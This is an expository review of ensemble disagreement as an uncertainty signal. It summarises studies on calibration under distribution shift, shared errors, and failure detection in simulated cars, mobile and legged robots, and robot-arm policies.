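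Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared ten-member versions of both methods on tabular data. One task was to predict house values in California. To create a shift, they removed every example in the top or bottom 2.5% of either of the two most influential numerical features from the training data. These examples made up roughly half of the test set. The table gives the average of each variance term, with the data scaled between 0 and 1.

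| Model | Predicted variance, familiar | Predicted variance, shifted | Disagreement, familiar | Disagreement, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.011 | 0.044 | none | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.386 |

All three models predicted more variance on the shifted data, so a variance head can give some warning by itself. But the predicted variance rose only three- to fourfold, while the deep ensemble's disagreement rose several hundredfold. With shared weights, disagreement still rose, but by less.

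On the shifted data, the deep ensemble's variance was on average much too large for its errors, and the single network's was much too small. The ensemble's mean squared error was 0.032 (a root mean squared error of about 0.18), while its average total variance was 0.417, about 13 times as large. The single network's mean squared error was 0.29 (a root mean squared error of 0.54), while its average variance was 0.044, less than a sixth as large. A few extreme houses could account for most of both average variances.

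The ranking of the two models also depended on the score. On both familiar and shifted California data, the deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood, but the single network had the best calibration. Blørstad and colleagues found that all the models' intervals were too wide on this dataset, and they argue that adding disagreement to the total variance made the ensembles' calibration worse. That cannot be the whole explanation on familiar data, where the single network and the deep ensemble had the same average total variance to three decimal places. The ensemble's mean may have been more accurate, which would make intervals that are already too wide cover even more of the true values.

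The scores probably differ on the shifted data because they weight large errors differently. Suppose a network predicts a variance of 0.04 for each of 100 houses and makes an error of 5 on one of them. That miss lowers coverage by only one percentage point, but it adds about 310 to the summed negative log-likelihood, which raises the average by about 3. A network can therefore have good coverage and still make a few extreme, confident errors. A safety engineer would want to know about those errors, so a calibration score alone is not enough to choose between the two models.

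Other datasets gave less dramatic results. In a small dataset on diabetes progression, neither variance term changed much under shift, but the models' errors didn't either, so there was little to warn about. In a task of predicting income from census data, the deep ensemble's disagreement rose slightly, from 0.027 to 0.031, but its total uncertainty fell from 0.291 to 0.253, so a warning based on the total would have been less likely to trigger. In forecasts of daily temperature, the single network's errors were larger on the predictions it rated as more certain, while both kinds of ensemble correctly ranked their forecasts by certainty.

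Ensembles whose members share weights did much worse on images. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the standard image corruptions at the highest severity. They measured disagreement as the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members' class probabilities.

| Model | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, damaged | Divergence, clean | Divergence, damaged |
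|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | none | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was hardly better calibrated than a single network, and its members gave nearly the same predictions. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were also almost identical. The AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar was 0.924 for the deep ensemble, 0.893 for the single network and 0.888 for BatchEnsemble.

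Blørstad and colleagues suggest that image networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ, because they already reuse the same weights across an image. They concede that this does not explain the result on handwritten digits, where Zamyatin and colleagues used an ordinary feed-forward network. Network size may also matter, since the 2020 study that introduced BatchEnsemble reported better results on images with larger networks and longer training.

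The deep ensemble's members disagreed more on damaged images, but not by enough to account for their mistakes. Their divergence rose almost fivefold, while the ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206. The ensemble labelled 57.5% of the damaged images correctly. If most of the gap was overconfidence, it assigned its chosen labels an average probability of about 78%.

### Errors that all the members share

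A short calculation shows why disagreement can fall so far behind. On a given input, write member m's prediction as

truth + b + eₘ

Here b is the error that would remain after averaging endlessly many networks trained in the same way, and eₘ is the part that depends on the random choices in training member m. The average of eₘ over those choices is zero, and its variance is τ². For an ensemble of M members,

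expected squared error of the ensemble's mean = b² + τ²/M

expected disagreement = τ² (M − 1)/M

The shared error b appears in the first line but not in the second. Suppose five networks all place a pedestrian about 2 metres too far to the left, with τ = 0.3 metres. The expected squared error is 4.018, and the expected disagreement is 0.072. If the shared error doubles to 4 metres, the squared error rises to about 16, while the disagreement stays the same. Using 100 networks instead of five reduces the original squared error only from 4.018 to 4.0009.

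Members share errors partly because they have the same training data and usually the same architecture. They can also learn the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if everyone who crossed a road in the training data used a marked crossing, all the networks could learn to rely on the painted stripes. On a road without stripes, they could then all predict that a person at the kerb will stay there. Members that start from the same pretrained network can also inherit its errors.

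In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) tested a deep ensemble that predicted, for every pixel in a photograph of a room, how the scene would look under different lighting. They damaged the test photographs in 11 ways at five intensities, then compared the ensemble's average error with the standard deviation of its predictions. The standard deviation rose with the error at first, but did not go above about 0.15 as the error continued to grow, so an alarm set at 0.2 would never have gone off.

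They note that shift can harm a model by raising its bias, which corresponds to b, rather than its variance. This fits their curve, although they did not measure bias and variance separately. A limited output range could also contribute, because it restricts how far apart predictions can be.

Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness. Yeo and colleagues changed the photographs slightly in directions that increased the error. Under their strongest attack, the error in predicted lighting (multiplied by 100) was 34.4 for a single network and 35.0 for the deep ensemble. For depth, the errors were 9.8 and 10.5. Training the members separately gave no protection, presumably because they relied on similar features of the image.

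### Giving members different evidence

More variety among the members can reduce the error they share, if it changes which errors they make. Yeo and colleagues gave one network the original photograph and each of seven others a different version of it, such as a greyscale image, a blurred image or an outline of its edges. A change in brightness may cause errors in the network that receives the original but leave the outline almost unchanged. Simple image filters produce these versions, so the method needs no extra labels.

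Each network also predicts an uncertainty for every pixel, and the ensemble weights its members by the inverse of their predicted variance. If one network predicts a variance of 0.04 and another predicts 1, their weights are in the ratio of 25 to 1, and the first supplies about 96% of the answer. This works only if the predicted variance rises when a network is wrong. As the variance head of an ordinary network often fails to do this, they added a second stage of training:

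1. Damage some training photographs with noise and blur.
2. Run the trained network on them and measure its actual errors.
3. Train its uncertainty output to match those errors, with a penalty that keeps its main predictions from changing.
4. Continue to train on undamaged photographs too, so that the network keeps what it learned from them.

The extra stage supplies known errors on inputs outside the original training data. In the test, which used other kinds of damage, the predicted uncertainty followed the error much more closely than before. Unlike the deep ensemble's disagreement, the full method's uncertainty kept rising as the predictions got worse. However, the two methods differed in both inputs and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the different versions of the photograph contributed.

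A test on ImageNet isolates the effect of different inputs on accuracy. Both ensembles had eight networks of the same design, averaged their probabilities equally and had no extra training on damaged images. On damaged photographs, the error score was 76.2 for a single network, 70.4 for the deep ensemble and 67.9 for the ensemble with different inputs, on a scale where an older network scores 100. The added gain from different inputs was therefore about half as large as the gain from ordinary ensembling. On clean photographs, the two ensembles had almost the same error, 21.5% and 21.6%.

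With the full method, an attacker had to mislead networks that relied on different cues. Under the strongest attack, its lighting error was 22.0, compared with 35.0 for the deep ensemble. Networks trained specifically against that attack had a much lower error of 8.2, but such training requires knowing the attack in advance.

Attempts to create variety without changing the evidence have had less success. Members with different weights can still use the same shortcut. Blørstad and colleagues tried to make BatchEnsemble's members more different by starting their vectors at right angles and by adding a penalty that kept them apart. Neither method did better than random starting values. Yeo and colleagues report that earlier methods for forcing variety had shown no significant advantage over ordinary deep ensembles on shifts other than attacks.

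Giving each network a different version of the input can help only if at least one version preserves what the task needs. Yeo and colleagues found that the blurred version helped most against noise and a sharpened one against changes in contrast, but nobody knows in advance which shift a robot will meet. All eight versions also come from one photograph, so if the camera misses a pedestrian in the dark, no filter can restore her. A filter can't supply examples missing from the training data either, such as a person pushing a bicycle.

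## What happened when cars and mobile robots met unfamiliar conditions?

Robots that acted on disagreement usually crashed less often in unfamiliar conditions than similar robots that ignored it. However, most of the tests ran in simulation, and robots that detected an unfamiliar scene did not always find a safe way through it. In one test with simulated pedestrians, a single network with dropout prevented more collisions than an ensemble.

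### A simulated car outside its home town

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of driving networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained the networks on recordings of the simulator's autopilot in a single town, then tested them on routes with hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which appeared in training.

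Each network rates a plan, which is a sequence of future positions, by how likely the autopilot would be to drive it. The network predicts a Gaussian for each position given the earlier ones, and the plan's log-likelihood, ℓ, is the sum of the log densities. With K networks, the uncertainty signal for a plan is

u = (1/K) Σ (ℓₖ − ℓ̄)²

where ℓ̄ is the average log-likelihood. This is not quite the variance of the members' means, because members with the same mean can still rate a plan differently if they predict different variances.

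The planner looks for a plan that ends near the goal and that the networks rate as likely. Suppose the car reaches its first roundabout and three of the networks rate three plans that all lead to the correct exit.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Highest | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across the island | −1 | −12 | −11 | −1 | −8 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Go round the wrong way | −9 | −2 | −13 | −2 | −8 | −13 | 20.7 |
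| Follow the curve | −5 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

An optimistic planner ranks each plan by its highest rating and drives across the island, while a worst-case planner uses the lowest rating and follows the curve. Averaging the ratings also selects the curve, because one very low log-likelihood pulls down the average for the plan that crosses the island. A car with only one of these networks could end up with any of the three plans.

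Filos and colleagues compared these three ways of using the ensemble with a single network of the same kind. They ran every route ten times and counted a run as a success if the car reached its destination without an infraction. The table gives the success rate, with infractions per kilometre in brackets. BusyTown is another group of routes in the benchmark.

| Planner | Unusual turns (7 routes) | Hills (4 routes) | Roundabouts (5 routes) | BusyTown (11 routes) |
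|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% (5.6) | 70% (6.9) | 20% (6.2) | 47% (8.5) |
| Ensemble, optimistic | 69% (7.9) | 75% (5.5) | 6% (6.8) | 51% (3.7) |
| Ensemble, average | 84% (7.9) | 98% (0.3) | 38% (5.5) | 65% (5.9) |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% (4.9) | 88% (1.8) | 42% (4.3) | 63% (3.2) |

The ensemble's benefit depended on how the planner used it. On roundabouts, the same ensemble succeeded in 42% of runs with worst-case planning but only 6% with optimistic planning, which was worse than a single network. The gain came from avoiding plans that had very low likelihood under some of the networks. Averaging did nearly as well as worst-case planning, and better on hills, so planning for the worst case was not necessary.

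The errors are wide. For worst-case planning on roundabouts, Filos and colleagues report a success rate of 42% ± 6.3 and describe the second figure as a standard error. But it is exactly the standard deviation we would get if the car completed two of the five routes in nine repetitions and three in the tenth. If every run had the same 42% chance of success, the standard deviation across repetitions of five runs would be about 22 points. Success therefore seems to have depended mainly on the route, with worst-case planning reliably completing about two roundabouts and the single network about one. The gap between 42% for worst-case planning and 20% for the single network could come from one extra roundabout.

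The infraction rates are harder to interpret. Worst-case planning had a lower rate than the single network on all four groups of routes, but averaging had a higher rate on unusual turns, even though it succeeded more often. A rival method that used one network and a camera had 3.7 infractions per kilometre on roundabouts, fewer than any version of the ensemble, but it completed just 8% of the runs, which limits the value of its low infraction rate.

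To test detection separately, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was useful for detecting crashes, but the single network's negative log-likelihood was not. They present this result as a plot and give no detection rate. The two methods were also tested on different scenes, since each was tested on its own crashes. Predicted variance is only one part of the negative log-likelihood, so the comparison did not test it on its own.

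Worst-case planning can weaken the warning because the car monitors the variance of the plan it has chosen. In the example, that variance is 0.7, even though the members disagree strongly about the other two plans.

The method of searching for a plan also affected safety. Choosing from 64 fixed plans was 20 times faster than gradually adjusting a plan and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was useless in unfamiliar ones. The fixed plans came from the autopilot's driving in the first town, so probably none of them fitted the new roads.

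### Asking the driver

In some scenes, the car detected the shift but still could not recover. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that asks for help:

1. Choose a plan and calculate its variance across the ensemble.
2. If the variance exceeds a threshold, ask an expert driver for a plan and follow it.
3. Store the scene and the expert's plan, and use them to update the networks.

The simulator's autopilot served as the expert. On the tasks where the ensemble had done worst, the success rate rose as the car received more demonstrations. But Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make the networks forget what they learned earlier. An autopilot is also easier to consult than a human driver, who may not be watching and may need several seconds to understand the scene.

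Worst-case planning also did slightly better than the single network on nuScenes, reducing the average position error in Boston by about 10%. However, Filos and colleagues could not control the split between training and test scenes, so this result is not evidence about distribution shift.

### Slowing down while learning

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) had already used ensembles to train two real robots, a quadrotor and a small radio-controlled car, to avoid obstacles using camera images. The robots had to learn by trial and error, so the aim was to make their early crashes happen at low speed.

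Their networks take an image and a planned sequence of movements and output a raw score for the risk of collision. Each network trains on its own resampled dataset, and dropout adds further variety. A function L turns the score into a probability, and the robot uses a cautious version:

collision probability = L(mean + λ × standard deviation), where L(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the networks and dropout passes. Suppose the mean score is −4 and the standard deviation is 3. The collision probability is then 1.8% with λ = 0 and 88% with λ = 2. The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed to get the collision penalty, so halving the speed at a given probability cuts the penalty by three quarters. The robot therefore tends to slow down when the networks disagree.

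Any added penalty could also reduce crashes simply by slowing the robot down. Kahn and colleagues tested this in simulation by replacing the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor no safer and worse at its task. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. With the real standard deviation, the quadrotor could become safer by giving up a little speed, which suggests that the networks disagreed more where caution was needed. No other test in this section checks this so directly.

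Kahn and colleagues used five networks in their hardware tests. The quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, starting from six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. Over five repetitions, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions when it used the networks' disagreement, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed. The car also had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it used disagreement, with about the same final performance, but this result comes from only two repetitions.

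The course was unfamiliar to the robots only because they had not yet learned it. Kahn and colleagues did not train them in one place and test them in another. Their comparison also included no variance head and did not separate the effects of resampling and dropout.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a similar rule for a drone. When several prediction heads disagree about what the drone will encounter next, the controller slows the drone, but never to less than half speed. If the disagreement exceeds a higher limit, the controller switches to a fallback.

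### A small car in another building

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, did test in a new place. They trained collision predictors on 53,018 short drives by a radio-controlled car in one building and tested them on 29,138 drives from another, with different corridors, floors and walls. The networks predicted the time until a collision, and the car called for human help whenever

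mean − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds

A larger β makes the car call for help more often. McAllister and colleagues varied β to compare the methods at the same level of autonomy. The single network produced no standard deviation, so the car using it called for help when the predicted time fell below an adjustable limit. The table gives the share of crashes that each method missed.

| Method | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
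|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10.4% | 18.3% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble with image translation | 8.6% | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| Dropout | 18.0% | 25.1% | 43.2% |
| Single network | 14.7% | 26.1% | 49.3% |
| Image novelty alone | 76.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% |

The ensemble missed fewer crashes than dropout or the single network at every level of autonomy. When the car drove itself 90% of the time, the ensemble missed about 35 crashes in 100 and the single network about 49. This is a clear gain, but missing a third of crashes is still unsafe. The rule also uses the predicted mean, so part of the gain may come from better predictions of collision time rather than from disagreement.

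McAllister and colleagues added a step of their own, image translation. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on images from the first building only. An image of an unfamiliar corridor therefore tends to come out looking like a familiar one. The car generates several versions of the image and predicts a collision time from each. The predictions agree if the versions differ only in floor colour, but disagree if an unknown object comes out as open floor in one version and as an obstacle in another. Image translation helped the single network and dropout in most cases, but it added little to the ensemble and made it slightly worse at 90% autonomy.

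The worst method was to call for help whenever the autoencoder rated an image as unlikely. Stopping at random half the time should avert about half the crashes, but this method averted less than a quarter. The likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. An unusual image also need not be dangerous, as with a strange ceiling, and a plain wall just ahead may look ordinary.

McAllister and colleagues scored all the methods on recordings of real drives and assumed that a call for help always prevented the crash. In real use, each intervention would change what happens next, and a person would sometimes respond too late. The tests therefore did not show that a car controlled by this system would crash less.

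### Faulty sensors and uncooperative pedestrians

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot avoiding pedestrians. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predicted the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible headings. The controller chose the heading with the lowest total penalty for predicted risk, variance and time to the goal. During training, the robot met one pedestrian at a time, and each pedestrian cooperated in avoiding it.

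The researchers then disturbed the robot's observations. The baseline was the same system without the penalty for variance. The table gives the variance summed over the 11 headings, the average per heading, and the effect on collisions. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25.

| Condition | Summed variance | Average variance | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | 0.03 | Similar |
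| Noise added to position and speed | 0.82 | 0.07 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | 0.18 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.12 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | 0.22 | Fewer |

The signal detected all four disturbances, but a larger rise in variance did not always come with a larger gain in safety. When observations were missing, the variance rose more than fivefold, but there were no fewer collisions than with the baseline, although the baseline took longer to reach its goal. When noise was added, the variance only doubled, but there were fewer collisions than with the baseline. When the position was hidden, the average variance was close to its maximum, which means that many predictions for the same heading were near zero and many others were near one.

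The controller's weights could, in principle, make the robot choose a certain collision over an uncertain one. After training, the penalty for each heading was 200 times the variance plus 25 times the collision probability. A heading with an average collision probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.22 therefore had a penalty of about 56, whereas a certain collision had a penalty of 25. This kind of controller works only if at least one available heading has both a low collision probability and low variance.

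Lütjens and colleagues also replaced the cooperative pedestrians with uncooperative ones, and the uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that this behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far from the robot. They also mention that dropout may have been overconfident. The first explanation is plausible because disagreement cannot detect a change in behaviour that leaves the inputs familiar, and the networks received only positions, velocities and sizes, which can be the same for both kinds of pedestrian.

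### A test that dropout won

Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ensemble of 20 networks with 20 dropout passes through one network. In their simulation, a robot learned by trial and error to swap places with one person, then faced noisy observations, noisy actions, faster people or more people. Each network or dropout pass output a mean and a variance for the robot's heading and speed. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the means across the 20 networks or passes.

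If this signal or a similar one from the hidden layers crossed a threshold while a person was close, a rule-based controller took over. It treated each person as 1.5 times their real size. The table shows how much heading uncertainty rose per unit of disturbance, relative to its starting value, and the share of collisions that switching controllers prevented.

| Change | Rise, dropout | Rise, ensemble | Prevented, dropout | Prevented, ensemble |
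|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 2.00 | 0.18 | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 0.67 | 0.16 | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 0.25 | 0 | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 1.99 | 0.82 | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better in every case. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was always high, so it could rise only a little when conditions changed. Noisy actions were hard for both methods, probably because the noise also disturbed the rule-based controller's commands.

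Flögel and colleagues' ensemble may have disagreed so much, even without any disturbance, because of how its members learned, though this explanation is untested. In Filos and colleagues' test, all the networks copied the same autopilot, so they had the same right answer to learn in each familiar scene. Flögel and colleagues' networks each developed their own way of behaving. One may have learned to pass a person on the left and another on the right. Both ways work, but the two networks would disagree strongly even in the scene they had practised most. Dropout creates variations of one network, which has settled on one way of passing, so they would disagree less.

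High starting uncertainty also makes a later rise look small relative to the starting value. For example, if a disturbance adds 0.02 to both signals, the relative rise is 2 for dropout starting at 0.01 and 0.25 for an ensemble starting at 0.08.

Several other choices favoured dropout. The researchers trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 but raised it to 0.5 when measuring uncertainty, and they report that a suitable rate was crucial. The ensemble had no comparable setting. The hidden-layer signal compared values at the same position, such as the tenth hidden value, across dropout passes or across networks. This makes sense for dropout because every pass uses the same network, but nothing makes separately trained networks use that position for the same feature.

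The researchers set the thresholds by hand after studying how each signal responded to the disturbances, so the alarms were already adapted to the kinds of shift in the test. The results also do not show how often the rule-based controller took over. More frequent handovers could therefore explain part of the advantage, as in Choi and colleagues' highway test. Training with just one person also made nearly every test scene unfamiliar to some degree.

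Dropout does not always outperform ensembles. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared the two methods as predictors of failures in self-driving systems. Ensembles of 5 or 50 networks had F₃ scores of 90 to 94%, compared with 73 to 76% for dropout. Under the most extreme external conditions, the ensembles' scores did not fall when they had to predict failures three seconds ahead.

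The F₃ score combines the share of failures that an alarm predicts with the share of its warnings that are correct, but gives much more weight to catching failures. An alarm that predicts 95% of failures scores about 90% even if 40% of its warnings are false. The score therefore shows that the ensembles rarely missed a failure, but not how often they would stop a car unnecessarily.

### Legged robots

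Some newer methods use disagreement to judge the ground ahead. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026) trains several small networks separately to predict traction from the terrain and the robot's speed. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) predicts where a robot's four feet will land, using three networks with 20 dropout passes each.

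Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used disagreement earlier, while the robot's controller was still learning. They trained a model to predict the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from recorded data. The controller then practised inside this model. Such practice is risky because the controller can discover movements that work only where the model is wrong. To discourage this, they reduced the reward at each step:

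adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

With λ at 0.5 or less, the controller earned high rewards inside the model but failed badly on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, it became too cautious. An intermediate value worked best, and Li and colleagues report successfully running a controller trained this way on the physical robot. The penalty teaches the controller to stay near the conditions in the recorded data, but it does not help the robot react to unfamiliar ones.

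Li and colleagues also found that disagreement closely followed the trend of the model's errors. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this on the released model, using ten 20-second recordings of the robot. Over forecasts of 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But only 4.6% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. If the errors were Gaussian, the standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

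Two features of the model help to explain this. Its five members are separate outputs on one shared network, so information that the shared layers discard cannot make their predictions differ. The program also averages the five predictions at each step and starts every member's next step from that average, so the members can diverge for only one step at a time while errors build up over the whole forecast. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

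These recordings all show one robot with one gait, and the released model may have trained on some of them. The disagreement was therefore far too small even without a deliberate shift. Singh trained no controller, so the effect on the robot's behaviour is unknown. The weight λ can correct for disagreement that is always too small by the same factor, but not for disagreement that shrinks relative to the error as the forecast gets longer.

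## Does disagreement work for robot arms and large pretrained robot policies?

Disagreement can help predict when a robot arm will fail, and it usually does so better than the spread of actions sampled from a single policy. It still misses many failures, and most of the tests ran in simulation. For large pretrained policies, the studies below used ensembles of only two to four copies, because every extra copy takes time to train and run.

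### Policies without a variance head

A policy is the network that chooses a robot's actions. Many current policies for robot arms have no variance head and generate actions from random noise instead. A flow policy starts with random numbers x and repeatedly updates them:

x ← x + Δt × u(x, t, o)

Here o is what the robot observes, t runs from 0 to 1, and the network outputs a velocity u, which gives the direction and speed at which x should change. After ten steps, for example, x has become a short sequence of movements. A diffusion policy similarly removes noise step by step. Vision-language-action policies are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, often using a flow for the last stage.

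Running one policy several times on the same observation, with different starting noise each time, can produce different actions. The amount they differ, called the sampled-action spread, is a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute. It has the same ambiguity as component spread in a mixture density network. If a robot can grasp a mug from the left or the right, the sampled actions may split between the two grasps although both work. If the object is unfamiliar, the actions may scatter just as widely because the policy has not learned which actions work. The spread can also be low when the robot fails, because the policy may repeat one memorised movement whatever the noise.

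*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a test for unfamiliar observations with action-chunk entropy, which measures the spread of sampled actions. A common version divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy of the cells that the sampled movements reach. If five samples all reach one cell, the entropy is zero. If they split three to two between two cells, it is 0.67 however far apart the cells are, whereas variance grows with the distance between them.

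Random network distillation is the test for unfamiliar observations. A network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data, and a large error on a new observation suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Later studies compared these two signals with disagreement.

### A chemistry robot with 15 networks

Small policies make a full ensemble affordable. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, used one to decide when a simulated laboratory robot should stop following its learned policy:

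1. Train 15 networks to copy demonstrations of a task, each on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations.
2. At every step, carry out the average of the 15 actions and calculate the variance of each of the seven action components.
3. Set a threshold for each component that 90%, 95% or 99% of the variances in successful runs do not exceed.
4. Mark a component as uncertain if its variance reaches the threshold at least eight times within about ten steps.
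5. If more than two components are uncertain, hand control to a rule-based controller.

The tasks were lifting a vessel, moving it to another instrument, and inserting a vial into a rack. The table gives the success rates over 300 runs per task, with the 90% threshold for switching.

| Task | One network | 15 networks | 15 networks with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 75.7% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
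| Pick and place | 67.7% | 83.0% | 96.7% |
| Insertion | 21.3% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

Part of the gain from using 15 networks instead of one may come from more training data. If the single network also trained on a quarter of the demonstrations, the ensemble had about four times as many to learn from. Larger ensembles didn't always do better. On insertion without switching, ten networks succeeded in 55% of runs and 15 networks in 42%. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging more networks made the movements smaller, so the robot ran out of time.

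Switching to the rule-based controller raised success on all three tasks, but this does not show that disagreement was a good signal for when to switch. The comparison did not include the rule-based controller alone or switching at random times. As in Choi and colleagues' highway test, a reliable backup could improve the results even if disagreement were a poor signal.

The effect on safety was less consistent. Jones and colleagues counted a safety incident whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In the insertion task, the rate was 62.3% with one network and 22.7% with 15 networks and switching, but the improvement came from the ensemble, and switching did not reduce the rate further. A badly released vial toppled out of the rack before the backup controller could help, and sometimes a vial sat slightly wrong in the rack without the variance reaching the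 threshold for switching. In the lifting task, the switch occasionally came at a bad moment and the backup controller tipped the object over.

Jones and colleagues expected disagreement to grow with the error in the predicted action as the robot moved away from the demonstrated states. They compared disagreement only with whether each run succeeded, and variances were lower in successful runs than in failed ones. At the chosen settings, the detector's F1 score, which gives equal weight to catching failures and avoiding false alarms, was between 0.87 and 0.91. A detector that flagged every run would score 0.67 if half the runs failed. Objects were placed randomly within the same area in training and testing, so the experiments did not test unfamiliar states. They also moved the pick-and-place policy to a real arm without retraining it, but did not report its success rate there.

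### Disagreement between fine-tuned copies

Pretraining 15 separate copies of a vision-language-action policy would be far too expensive. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes one pretrained policy twice on the same data, in different random orders. The two copies may share errors from pretraining, but they can still disagree about actions that fine-tuning did not determine.

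The signal, velocity-field disagreement, compares the copies while they generate an action:

1. Give both copies the same observation and the same starting noise.
2. Let the first copy turn the noise into an action in ten steps.
3. At each step, give both copies the first copy's unfinished action and calculate the squared difference between their velocities.
4. Multiply each difference by t / (1 − t), then average over the steps.
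5. Repeat with the second copy leading and with other starting noise, and average the results.

The weight is 0.11 at t = 0.1 and 9 at t = 0.9, so differences near the end count most. Römer and colleagues prove that, with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the weighted sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. This divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical.

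Comparing one sampled action from each copy of the policy can make identical copies appear to disagree, and comparing their velocity fields avoids this. Suppose two identical copies each grasp a mug at −1 or 1 with equal probability. Independently sampled actions differ by 2 half the time, so their average distance is 1. The velocity-field disagreement is zero because both copies have the same velocity field.

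Römer and colleagues tested the signal as a failure alarm in three settings. In one simulation, a simple policy trained from scratch pushed a T-shaped block. In another, LIBERO-Plus, large policies did household tasks after changes such as different object layouts and camera angles. In the third setting, a real arm stacked bowls, put a bowl on a plate or put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The team set the alarm thresholds using only successful runs, then measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left without an alarm. Guessing gives 50% on this measure.

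Two copies reached 64% on the block, 79% on LIBERO-Plus and 73% on the real arm. They averaged 72%, compared with 61% for action-chunk entropy. About 81% of successful runs passed without an alarm. If the 72% and 81% averages cover the same runs, the alarm detected only about 63% of failures. Detectors of unfamiliar observations raised many more false alarms, because the policies could often cope with a strange scene. With random network distillation, for example, only 54% of successful runs passed without an alarm.

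On the real arm, Römer and colleagues also varied the amount of computation.

| Signal on the real arm | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies, one noise sample and one flow time | 70% | 32 ms |
| One copy and a version with random changes to its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

With the same amount of computation, a second trained copy did only two points better than random changes to the first copy's weights. Two signals based on sampled actions, action-chunk entropy and consistency over time, did much worse, at 43% and 54%.

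### Did the copies detect failures or missing demonstrations?

Römer and colleagues also checked whether a policy succeeded less often on the tasks where its copies disagreed more. For the SmolVLA policy, the rank correlation between low disagreement and success was 0.71, compared with 0.31 for low action-chunk entropy. For two other policies, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.44 for disagreement, and 0.14 and −0.29 for entropy. The negative value means that the policy's sampled actions tended to vary more on tasks where it succeeded more often.

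*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SmolVLA test and found a similar correlation for disagreement, 0.75. But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Three of the ten tasks were in the original training data and seven were not, so a signal could score well by separating these two groups. Separating them is useful, but it does not show that disagreement can identify the dangerous situations within one task.

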